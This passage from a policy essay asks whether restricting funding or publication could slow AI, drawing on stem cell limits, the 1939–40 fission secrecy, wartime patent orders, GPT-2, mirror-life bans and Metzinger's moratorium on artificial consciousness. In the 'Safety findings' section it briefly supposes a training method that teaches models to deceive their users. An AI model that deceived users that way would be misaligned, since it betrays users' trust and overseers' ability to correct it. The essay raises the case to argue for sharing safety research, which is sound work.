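Congress voted in 2006 and again in 2007 to loosen the limits, and Bush vetoed both bills. In March 2009 President Obama removed the limits by executive order, a little over seven and a half years after Bush announced them. The NIH approved the first new lines that December and has now approved 503.

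American rules on fetal tissue from abortions have changed even faster. Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research* reports that the first Trump administration restricted such research in June 2019, that Biden lifted the restrictions in April 2021, and that the NIH stopped all funding for it in January 2026. A limit that a president can impose alone lasts only as long as presidents support it, so scientists who expect the next president to lift it have reason to keep their skills and materials ready. The Dickey-Wicker amendment has survived since 1996 under presidents of both parties, probably because removing it requires a majority in Congress.

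The dispute over embryos reopened in January 2026, when the NIH paused the approval of new lines while it asked scientists whether they still needed embryonic cells. The 503 approved lines remain available. Twenty-three abortion opponents called the research a "moral blot on the NIH" and asked the agency to permanently stop accepting applications for new lines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research*. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, wants the pause lifted, although it accepts that existing lines are enough for checking reprogrammed cells.

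The NIH justifies both 2026 changes mostly by pointing to better technology. In 2019 the government had based its fetal tissue rules on the dignity of human life, but in 2026 the NIH said that newer methods were more relevant and that use of the tissue had declined. It makes a similar argument about embryonic cells, noting that it has approved no new line since December 2023. Good substitutes may make these limits last longer than Bush's, because fewer scientists will fight to remove them, but the limits will also prevent less research than his did.

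### What public funders could reach in AI

A funder can restrict only the research it pays for. WXXI News reports that the NIH has an annual budget of $47.5 billion and distributes more than 80% of it as grants, which support a large part of American neuroscience. Most of the money for frontier AI comes from companies and their investors, who do not need a public funder's approval. The earlier estimate of AI research spending, $100–200 billion a year, is roughly two to four times the entire NIH budget.

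Refusing public money could therefore affect AI mainly through university science. Neuroscience is the clearest case, along with the brain maps and recording tools that public programmes pay for. Cutting grants to academic computer scientists might also affect AI, because the grants help train people whom AI companies later hire, but this would take years to matter and the companies could train people themselves. Refusing public money would have almost no effect on the chips and data that companies buy for their largest models.

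Limits on embryonic stem cells themselves would matter even less. The cells' closest connection to AI is that scientists can grow human neurons from them, as Gage did, to study how brain cells develop and behave, but scientists can now also grow neurons from reprogrammed skin cells.

The stem cell figures allow a rough estimate of how long a similar restriction on neuroscience would delay advanced AI. Suppose the restriction caused the same losses over seven years, again in a field where Americans do half of the world's work, and that neuroscience supplies 3% of AI's progress. By the earlier formula, advanced AI would arrive about 16 days later. If advanced AI were only five years away and neuroscience took two years to affect it, only the losses of the first three years would count, and the delay would be about nine days.

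Neuroscience might recover more slowly than stem cell research did. Furman and colleagues warn that private money may be able to replace public money only in small fields and at a few institutions. A few donors could match $24 million a year but would find it much harder to replace the hundreds of millions that the NIH spends on monkey brain research alone. Clinical neuroscience and work at poorer universities might never find new sponsors.

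Private money would most easily replace public funding for work that AI developers wanted. Flourish's $500 million would have paid for about twenty years of federal embryonic stem cell research at the 2005 rate. If such investors took over the promising projects, AI would lose less than the average loss across neuroscience suggests, because the projects left without a sponsor would mostly be ones that AI developers did not need.

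Public funders can sometimes influence work they do not pay for, as they did with the rule about separate laboratories. Universities accepted that rule to keep their other federal grants. An AI company that receives no federal grants would lose nothing by refusing such a condition, though a university scientist who works with the company might lose grants.

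## Withholding research results, from nuclear fission to language models

AI companies can do without public grants, but they learn from what other people publish. Someone who wants to slow them could therefore try to keep useful results from circulating. Physicists tried this with nuclear fission just before the Second World War.

### Szilard's campaign of 1939

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike other nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of this in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that would behave this way. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with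 a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science. The mechanisms Szilard then had in mind would indeed have failed.

In January 1939, while in New York, Szilard learned of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. Physicists did not yet know whether a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi was about to investigate this at Columbia University, and when Szilard asked him to keep the work secret, he answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and regarded publication as part of scientific morality. Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was the only other one doing a similar experiment, and said that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

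Fermi's group found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have the *Physical Review* hold back the Columbia papers, and on 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would go privately to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark.

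Most of the people Szilard's friends approached agreed. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the secret but went along, and a group in Washington that had also seen neutrons from uranium promised to withhold its future papers. Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team expected that somebody else would publish first and that they would then lose both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that private copies could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken American news report had led them to think the secret was already out. As far as they knew, the scheme came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written.

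On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three scientists in Germany wrote to the authorities there. A secret German meeting on fission followed on 29 April (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

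Weart believes the campaign nearly succeeded. It did need only one more important signature, but I doubt that the signature would have delayed other physicists for long. Ord notes that once they had heard of fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently, all within about a week. Few laboratories could count the neutrons, but German physicists had read the same papers on fission and had strong reasons to try.

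### The censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans kept publishing. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard also saw that secrecy harms a young physicist more than a famous one, and suggested a fund to compensate those who gave up a publication. The government committee on uranium left the matter to the physicists.

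That spring Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore serve as a *moderator*, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he complied after George Pegram, a senior colleague, took Szilard's side. Louis Turner of Princeton had written a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. He did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb, but he agreed in May to delay publication.

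People who censor themselves can hold back only what they recognise as dangerous. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process but had not seen its connection with fission. Soviet censors later made the same kind of mistake with Ufimtsev's work on radar.

The letter brought protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, set up a better system. Journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to his committee, which passed the harmless ones and circulated the others among a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government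 involvement.

### The effect on Germany

The carbon measurement is the withheld result most likely to have mattered. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbed more than twice as many neutrons as Fermi's figure implied. German scientists gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

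*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this look less likely. German graphite really was too impure. The graphite that Bothe tested absorbed neutrons as if it contained 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 for the purest graphite in Fermi's first reactor. The American graphite was purer mainly because it was made from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi had measured carbon. Another German physicist found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about it when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, and judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. With Fermi's figure, the Germans might have learned sooner what was wrong with their graphite, but they would still have lacked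 the coke to make it purer.

Walker, a historian of the German project, considers the German and American programmes comparable until the summer of 1942, two years into American censorship. If he is right, the censorship is unlikely to have had a large effect by then. After that, the Americans invested massively, while war damage made German research difficult and sometimes impossible. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study for the AI risk institute, similarly suggests that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

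The campaign's effect on American institutions is more certain. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted for the same study, the historian credits the campaign with the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds. Government scientists and then the army took over that system. Its creators expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

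Szilard suppressed papers to keep Germany from getting the bomb first, not to delay it everywhere. At the same time, he was urging the American government to fund the research, and he later helped build the first reactor. The case is therefore evidence about slowing a rival, but it provides almost no evidence about whether secrecy can slow the leader.

### Secret patents

Physicists censored themselves over fission, but in other fields the US government could compel inventors to keep quiet. A law of July 1940 allowed the Patent Office to order secrecy for any invention whose disclosure might harm public safety or defence, and from 1941 offenders could go to prison for up to two years. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) puts the number of wartime orders at more than 11,000, or about one for every 25 patent applications. The orders covered radar, codes, synthetic rubber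 and much else. The government lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

Gross used this common end date to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. Officials had picked out the more important patents to keep secret, so comparing them with other patents was not enough to show the effect of secrecy. But an application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. Gross therefore counted how often later patents cited each secret patent, compared this with the count for ordinary patents of the same year and technology, and checked whether secret patents did worse in this comparison if they were filed earlier in the war.

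He found this pattern only among firms and inventors without a contract from the government's wartime research office, not across all patents. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once than those from 1940. He detected no effect for contractors' patents, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. Sandberg's remark that secrecy orders reduced further invention therefore holds mainly for people outside the war effort.

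Among those outsiders, the shortfall appeared in inventions made three or four years after the secret one, then faded. Gross infers that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions among them but did not suppress the ideas permanently. American patents did not list citations until 1947, so he could not trace earlier follow-on work. He also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after the war.

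Small firms with many secret patents in a field were also more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Products based on secret patents seem to have reached the market later too. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

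The orders seem to have succeeded in hiding technology. Gross tracked new words from the titles of wartime patents through books and the text of other patents. Words from secret patents became noticeably more common only in 1945, when the orders ended. Officials have used the power much more sparingly since, issuing 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications from 2005 to 2015, or about one in 5,000.

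### The bird flu papers

The question came up again in 2011, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, an American biosecurity board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Public health researchers who needed the details were to receive them privately, but there was no system for deciding who qualified. In March 2012 the board examined revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

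The board had stepped in late. The scientists had finished the experiments, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and reviewers had read the manuscripts. The US government later turned to restricting funding, which can stop an experiment before anyone does it. From October 2014 to December 2017 it paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, then replaced the pause with reviews of individual projects. An executive order of May 2025 again suspended federal money for dangerous experiments of this kind, until the White House had written a stricter policy. It also ended federal funding for such experiments in China and other countries of concern.

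These rules don't directly affect AI, which draws little on virology. But an AI company that withholds a paper is in the same position as the board was in 2011, because the researchers already know the result.

### GPT-2 and publication norms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It released a small version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, report that some researchers welcomed the debate, while one critic suggested that the decision was either futile or a way to generate hype.

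Other groups soon offered similar tools. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, mentions a platform from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that could write fake news on any topic, and a language model that the start-up AI21 Labs let anyone use online. He expected that misusing such tools would take less and less skill.

Hagendorff also ranks what researchers can share, from a bare idea through a detailed paper, training data and a trained model to a finished product. OpenAI held back the trained GPT-2 model but published a paper explaining its method. Withholding the model could hinder a propagandist who couldn't train one, but it could do little to slow a rival laboratory, which mostly needed the idea and the news that it worked. A publication norm meant to delay advanced AI would have to start with the earlier items on Hagendorff's scale, restricting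 ideas and methods even when they come with no usable program.

In 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya proposed that AI researchers learn from computer security, where people who find a flaw often tell the software's maker first so that it has time to fix it. They asked what to release, when and to whom, and who should decide. They also suggested looking for dangers before research begins, as ethics boards do in medicine, but conceded that this is hard in AI because much of the research produces general capabilities with many possible uses. Wilson's earlier treaty plan had also included oversight of publications, but Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that secrecy might give a few wealthy companies and nations too much control over AI.

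### What companies withhold now

Competition has since led AI companies to withhold far more than these proposals called for. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no information about the model's size, training data, computing power or training method, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, which had published many of the field's best-known papers, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former and current staff told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its competitive position.

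The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be due to the researchers changing some of the questions and adding companies. Developers disclosed especially little about their training data and computing power. Copyright lawsuits give them another reason to say little about data.

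These companies already withhold much of what an advocate of publication limits might want withheld, and they do it to stay ahead. If secrecy slows AI, the current rate of progress already reflects some of that slowing, and a new rule would affect only the results that companies still publish.

### What secrecy does to the pace

A company that withholds a method doesn't slow itself, because it can still use the method and read whatever its rivals publish. Outsiders must wait for a leak or repeat the work. The leading company loses something only when others withhold results it would have used.

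The earlier model of slower progress can illustrate the difference with invented figures. Suppose that a leading company gets 30% of its algorithmic progress from other people's publications and a smaller developer gets 80%. All publication then stops, and each replaces half of what it has lost. If algorithms account for 0.4 of progress, and there is no lag because developers can try a new idea within days, a capability five years away would reach the leader about four months late and the smaller developer about 11 months late. Advanced AI arrives when the first developer builds it, so the world would get it about four months late. If only the leader stopped publishing, the arrival of advanced AI would not be delayed.

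Secrecy can also slow a leader if it keeps results from the leader's own staff. Ord describes how American scientists overlooked for two years that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons. British scientists had worked this out and sent a report, but the chairman of the American committee filed it without showing it to his colleagues. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, warned President Truman that scientific secrets could not be kept from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. An AI company that divides its staff into teams that can't share results would slow its own research in a similar way, though it can choose how finely to divide them.

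Methods may also spread too fast for secrecy to matter much. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The history of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fits this estimate. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and hid its raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model with comparable results and published a description of its training.

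Four months is only a rough sign of how fast methods spread, because Epoch's estimate compares what models can do and does not trace how their developers learned to build them. An open developer may have discovered the same method independently, or trained its model on a closed model's answers without learning the method. Open developers may also trail because they have fewer chips, in which case the ideas have spread faster than the gap suggests. The real gap may also be longer than four months, because companies use new models internally before releasing them and some open models do better on standard tests than in ordinary use.

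Even a short lead could be useful to people worried about AI. A company that is four months ahead can pause for up to four months to test a dangerous model without being overtaken, and better secrecy would lengthen that time. But the company would have to choose to pause, and its closest rival may be another closed laboratory only weeks behind. A rule that applied to every developer would avoid this problem, and a treaty drafted in 2025 would limit the publication of some AI research as part of a wider ban.

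### Safety findings

Secrecy can also hide what companies learn about safety. If a company discovers that a common training method teaches models to deceive their users, its competitors need to know before they use the same method. Regulators and the public need to know too.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that a laboratory could publish tests that reveal dangerous behaviour while withholding the methods that make models more capable. Breit's committee sorted papers in much this way, and the people who needed the sensitive ones could still read them.

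Deciding which results to withhold is harder in AI because the same result often both improves safety and speeds up development. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, partly to make AI follow human wishes. The method then helped turn language models into successful products such as ChatGPT. A committee deciding whether to release it as safety research would have had to choose between speeding up the whole industry and depriving other laboratories of a way to control their models.

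Who decides what to withhold also matters. Breit and his colleagues gained nothing by suppressing a paper, but a company that reviews its own safety results may prefer to publish the reassuring ones. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures and institutions to govern these decisions, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

Selective release would still leave independent safety researchers at a disadvantage. Many work at universities or small institutes and rely on published methods even more than a small AI company does. In the illustration above, the end of publication delays the leader by four months and a developer who depends on others by 11 months. If independent safety researchers are as dependent as that developer, they fall further behind the systems they are trying to make safe. To prevent this, companies would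 have to give outside researchers private access to their models and methods, much as Szilard's 1939 scheme would have sent manuscripts to cooperating laboratories.

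## Stopping the research that would lead to mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a detailed warning against creating **mirror life**, meaning organisms built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. The danger was probably at least ten years away, whereas Szilard in 1939 had asked physicists to keep quiet about a danger that other laboratories were about to discover.

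AI developers use nothing from this research, so stopping it would not delay AI. But anyone restricting a neighbouring field would have to decide, as these scientists do, which earlier work to forbid when the dangerous product does not yet exist and much of the research leading to it is useful.

### What the scientists fear

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called *chirality*. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Evolution works in small steps, so it could not reverse all these molecules at once. But a laboratory might one day assemble a bacterium from reversed parts, and with suitable food it would live and divide as an ordinary bacterium does.

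*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argued that mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Immune systems depend on the shapes of molecules. To make antibodies, for example, the body usually cuts up a microbe's proteins and displays the pieces, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. A healthy immune system clears the ordinary bacteria that regularly enter through small breaks in the skin or gut, but mirror bacteria might multiply unchecked. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them.

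Mirror bacteria might also find enough food. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers could enable a mirror strain to use ordinary glucose too. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They also did not trust safeguards. Someone could make a strain depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error might end that dependence, and another engineer could remove it fairly easily. People could release mirror viruses to attack the bacteria, but according to the accompanying technical report, which Hanks quotes, this has "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

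Nobody has tested these predictions on a mirror bacterium, because none exists. In *Danger in the mirror* (2026), Tom Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, but that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. Immune systems also recognise microbes by their sugar chains, whose handedness already varies between species. British scientific advisers noted that reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's Russian-language news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Adamala and colleagues think a bacterium that meets little immune resistance might not need any special means of infection. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that some researchers thought alarms and moratoriums were premature. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wants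 laboratories to test immune recognition now, which they can do without making progress towards a mirror cell.

### Which step to forbid

A mirror bacterium would probably come from combining two lines of research. Chemists can already make large working mirror proteins and mirror DNA a thousand or more units long. Other scientists are trying to assemble an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. If they succeed, someone could follow their method using mirror versions of the same parts. Scientists might also engineer an ordinary bacterium to make mirror molecules, then convert it in stages into a mirror one.

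A mirror ribosome would make the first route much easier. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins from genetic instructions. Even the simplest free-living bacteria need hundreds of different proteins, and making each one chemically is laborious. A mirror ribosome could produce them from mirror RNA.

Adamala and colleagues would forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. They want no new limits on making other mirror molecules, and think research on synthetic cells that does not directly enable a mirror bacterium should continue.

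Some people would stop the research at an earlier step. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever put it into a living or synthetic cell. Slides from a presentation at the US National Academies opposed funding or conducting any research aimed at establishing "key enabling technologies". Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

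The main objection to stopping the research at an early stage is the loss of medicines. The body has trouble recognising mirror drugs and mirror bacteria and breaking them down. This could make the bacteria dangerous, but it might also help the drugs last longer and provoke fewer immune reactions, which would suit patients with chronic illnesses.

| Step | Other uses | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
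| Individual mirror proteins, DNA and RNA | Long-lasting drugs, research tools | Adamala and colleagues want no new limits on research, but would consider monitoring some purchases |
| Synthetic cells of ordinary handedness | Basic biology | They would let most work continue |
| Mirror ribosome | Easier production of mirror drugs | Disputed: some scientists would forbid it |
| Complete mirror genome or set of proteins | Few, apart from building a mirror cell | They would forbid it |
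| Mirror bacterium | Drug production, also possible by other means | They would forbid it |

How close legal research can bring someone to making a mirror cell depends on which steps the rules forbid. Suppose, as a made-up example, that making a mirror ribosome would take four years and turning it into a living cell another two. If the rules forbid only the second step, legal work will eventually leave a rule-breaker two years from a mirror cell. Forbidding the ribosome as well would keep that person six years away, but patients might lose some useful drugs. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

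### What institutions had done by October 2026

Most of the international response consists of statements. At a 2025 biotechnology conference named after Asilomar, participants signed a declaration that nobody should create mirror life unless future research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Tom Ireland reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The committee is only advisory, and an earlier note by its members on synthetic biology (UNESCO, 2024) includes a disclaimer that the note does not necessarily represent the views of member states. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also want international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible, according to United Nations University. The US National Academies and the Institut Pasteur have held meetings or talks on the risks, but Fady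 was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not put a moratorium in place.

Funders have gone further, and they have influence because public grants paid for much of the early work. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related research. In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy published the statement *Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms*. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* grant pays for scientists to discuss the threat, and Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* says the foundation also refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

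The firmest rule so far is the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) issued in July 2026. The government had promised a stricter policy when it paused funding for dangerous virus experiments in 2025. The new policy bars federal money for research that makes a biological agent more harmful, which, according to a footnote, "includes creation of mirror organisms". Scientists and institutions that break the rules may lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to put the requirements into their grants and contracts, and the 2025 funding pause continues until the new system is working.

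The policy is a condition on funding, so a company spending its own money could still legally try to build a mirror cell. According to the policy, stopping all such work would take further legislation. Universities with federal life-science grants must also report dangerous research funded by other sources, while institutions without federal money are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, said in September that no government had yet banned mirror life research by statute. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published 11 days after the policy, still said that governments had not articulated a response.

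The policy also leaves the dispute over precursors unsettled. It names mirror organisms but not mirror ribosomes or genomes. An independent body must review work that could produce a forbidden result, but only if experts would expect that result with "non-trivial likelihood". Scientists making a mirror ribosome could argue that an organism is still too far off to require review. Purely computational work is generally exempt, even if it designs new organisms. KZ24 reports that *The Economist* has called for limits on AI systems that might help with such research and for checks on orders for unusual biochemical components.

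Other parts of the policy show how vague limits on research can stop useful work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous pathogens, told reporters that the policy might be too lax or too strict. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects halted in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

### Why agreement was easier than it would be for AI

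Leading researchers in the field signed the warning, including some who had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, its first author, told Zimmer (2024) that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life". Nobody of comparable standing in the field had signed Szilard's appeal to Joliot. Most of the signatories of the mirror-life warning were sceptical at first. Some scientists had raised the danger in *Science* as early as 1992, yet funders were still paying for work on mirror cells in 2019.

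The inquiry began partly outside the field. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Open Philanthropy, which funds work on threats to humanity, began paying for Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research in 2019, including research on mirror life. Outsiders can therefore start such a process, but they need to convince the researchers whose work they want to stop. Prominent AI researchers have also warned about their own field, without persuading their colleagues to stop. Neuroscientists who study monkeys have mostly campaigned to protect their experiments. A ban on primate research could end their main line of work, whereas a biologist who gives up mirror cells can still study synthetic cells or mirror drugs.

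The scientists were also giving up little of commercial value. WHO and Adamala et al. agree that chemists could make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars to create mirror microbes. Flourish raised that much in one round for brain-inspired AI because investors expected a return. Few investors have a similar reason to pay for a mirror bacterium, so public funders and charities could stop most of the work by refusing to fund it, whereas the same refusal would barely affect AI companies.

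In a report summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND expects three kinds of people to still be tempted to make a mirror bacterium: those who reject the warning, those who think they can control the risk, and those who want a weapon they believe they could control. RAND considers secrecy unworkable because the materials and skills exist around the world. It wants the United States to work with China from the start. There is some basis for this, since Chinese scientists helped write the 2024 warning and several sit on a policy group on mirror life at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. An agreement on AI would be harder because a government can expect large economic and military gains from leading in AI, while a mirror bacterium that escaped could kill the population of the country that made it.

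Finally, mirror life is distant and fairly easy to define. Chemists can test the handedness of a molecule and biologists can tell whether a cell reproduces, but nobody has a comparable test that separates AGI from ordinary software. AI developers also sell systems at each stage of progress, so a limit at any stage would take something away from companies and their customers. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, call the emerging agreement on mirror life a rare opportunity to prevent a global threat, but AI is already well past that stage.

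Whole brain emulation, which could contribute to AI, is distant and definable, has few researchers and earns almost nothing, so its scientists might be able to agree not to complete a human emulation. But the critic of this research mainly fears partial brain emulations, which are precursors with uses of their own, like mirror ribosomes. Inspectors could identify the factories that make advanced chips, and AI depends heavily on those chips, but so does much of the rest of the economy.

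## Proposed moratorium on research into artificial consciousness

Some philosophers want to halt research before anyone builds a conscious machine, much as the mirror-life scientists want to halt research before anyone creates mirror life. A laboratory could recognise mirror life if it appeared, but nobody yet knows how to recognise a conscious machine. A being is *conscious* if it has subjective experiences, and *sentient* if some of them feel good or bad. A machine that could suffer would plausibly be a **moral patient**, a being whose interests count for its own sake. Restricting research on this ground might barely affect AI or might stop its most advanced work altogether, depending on what is covered.

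### Metzinger's case for starting with a ban

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims to create conscious experience in machines or knowingly risks creating it. He calls such experience *synthetic phenomenology*. He fears an "explosion" of negative synthetic phenomenology, with vast numbers of artificial beings in states they would escape if they could. In his view, the evolution of nervous systems was already one explosion of suffering, and people should not start another.

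Metzinger argues that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious programs might multiply until they far outnumbered people, perhaps irreversibly. There is no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so nobody can work out how likely this outcome is. Metzinger thinks it is unethical to run a risk this large when its likelihood can't be calculated. He adds that anyone who accepts this should also want to reduce the ignorance behind it, so he would fund research into what suffering is. The findings could end the ban early or extend it beyond 2050.

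The argument for a moratorium prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally could object that a ban might also prevent a vast number of happy artificial lives. But a temporary ban would only postpone those lives, while a mistake made in creating artificial consciousness might be permanent.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the proposal unsound as formulated and says it rests on a category error. It describes Metzinger as predicting an explosion of human-like suffering, but he did not assume that machines would suffer as we do. He thought their suffering might be so alien that we could fail to notice it.

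To guide the research, Metzinger proposed four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own. Some of its states must be bad for it. And it must be unable to experience those states as mere representations, much as someone looking through a clean window doesn't see the glass. If engineers could reliably block any one of these conditions, the system could not suffer. He doesn't claim that meeting all four is enough to produce suffering, but as a precaution he would treat any system with a conscious self-model, however rudimentary, as an object of moral concern.

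Some engineers might have a reason to leave all four in place. Metzinger warns that suffering could become commercially attractive if it helped AI systems learn faster, as it helps animals. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), a reply to him, raises doubts about whether a machine could have the benefits of pain without the suffering. Metzinger also concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first creates it.

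He had made a similar proposal to the European Parliament in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2018), asking the EU to ban such research on its own territory and seek international agreements. He expected companies to move AI research to countries with lax standards, as they move profits to avoid tax, and he thought current incentives made a global agreement highly unlikely. He cited the pause that influenza researchers imposed on themselves as a model for a voluntary halt.

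### Research under conditions, or none at all

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, reject the moratorium. They describe it as a halt to AI consciousness research, but Metzinger's proposal was narrower, and he wanted much of that science funded. They actually disagree with him over experiments, as they would let an organisation build a system that may well be conscious if this would contribute significantly to preventing mistreatment or to understanding the risks and benefits of conscious AI. The organisation would also have to minimise any suffering, for example by running few copies for short periods.

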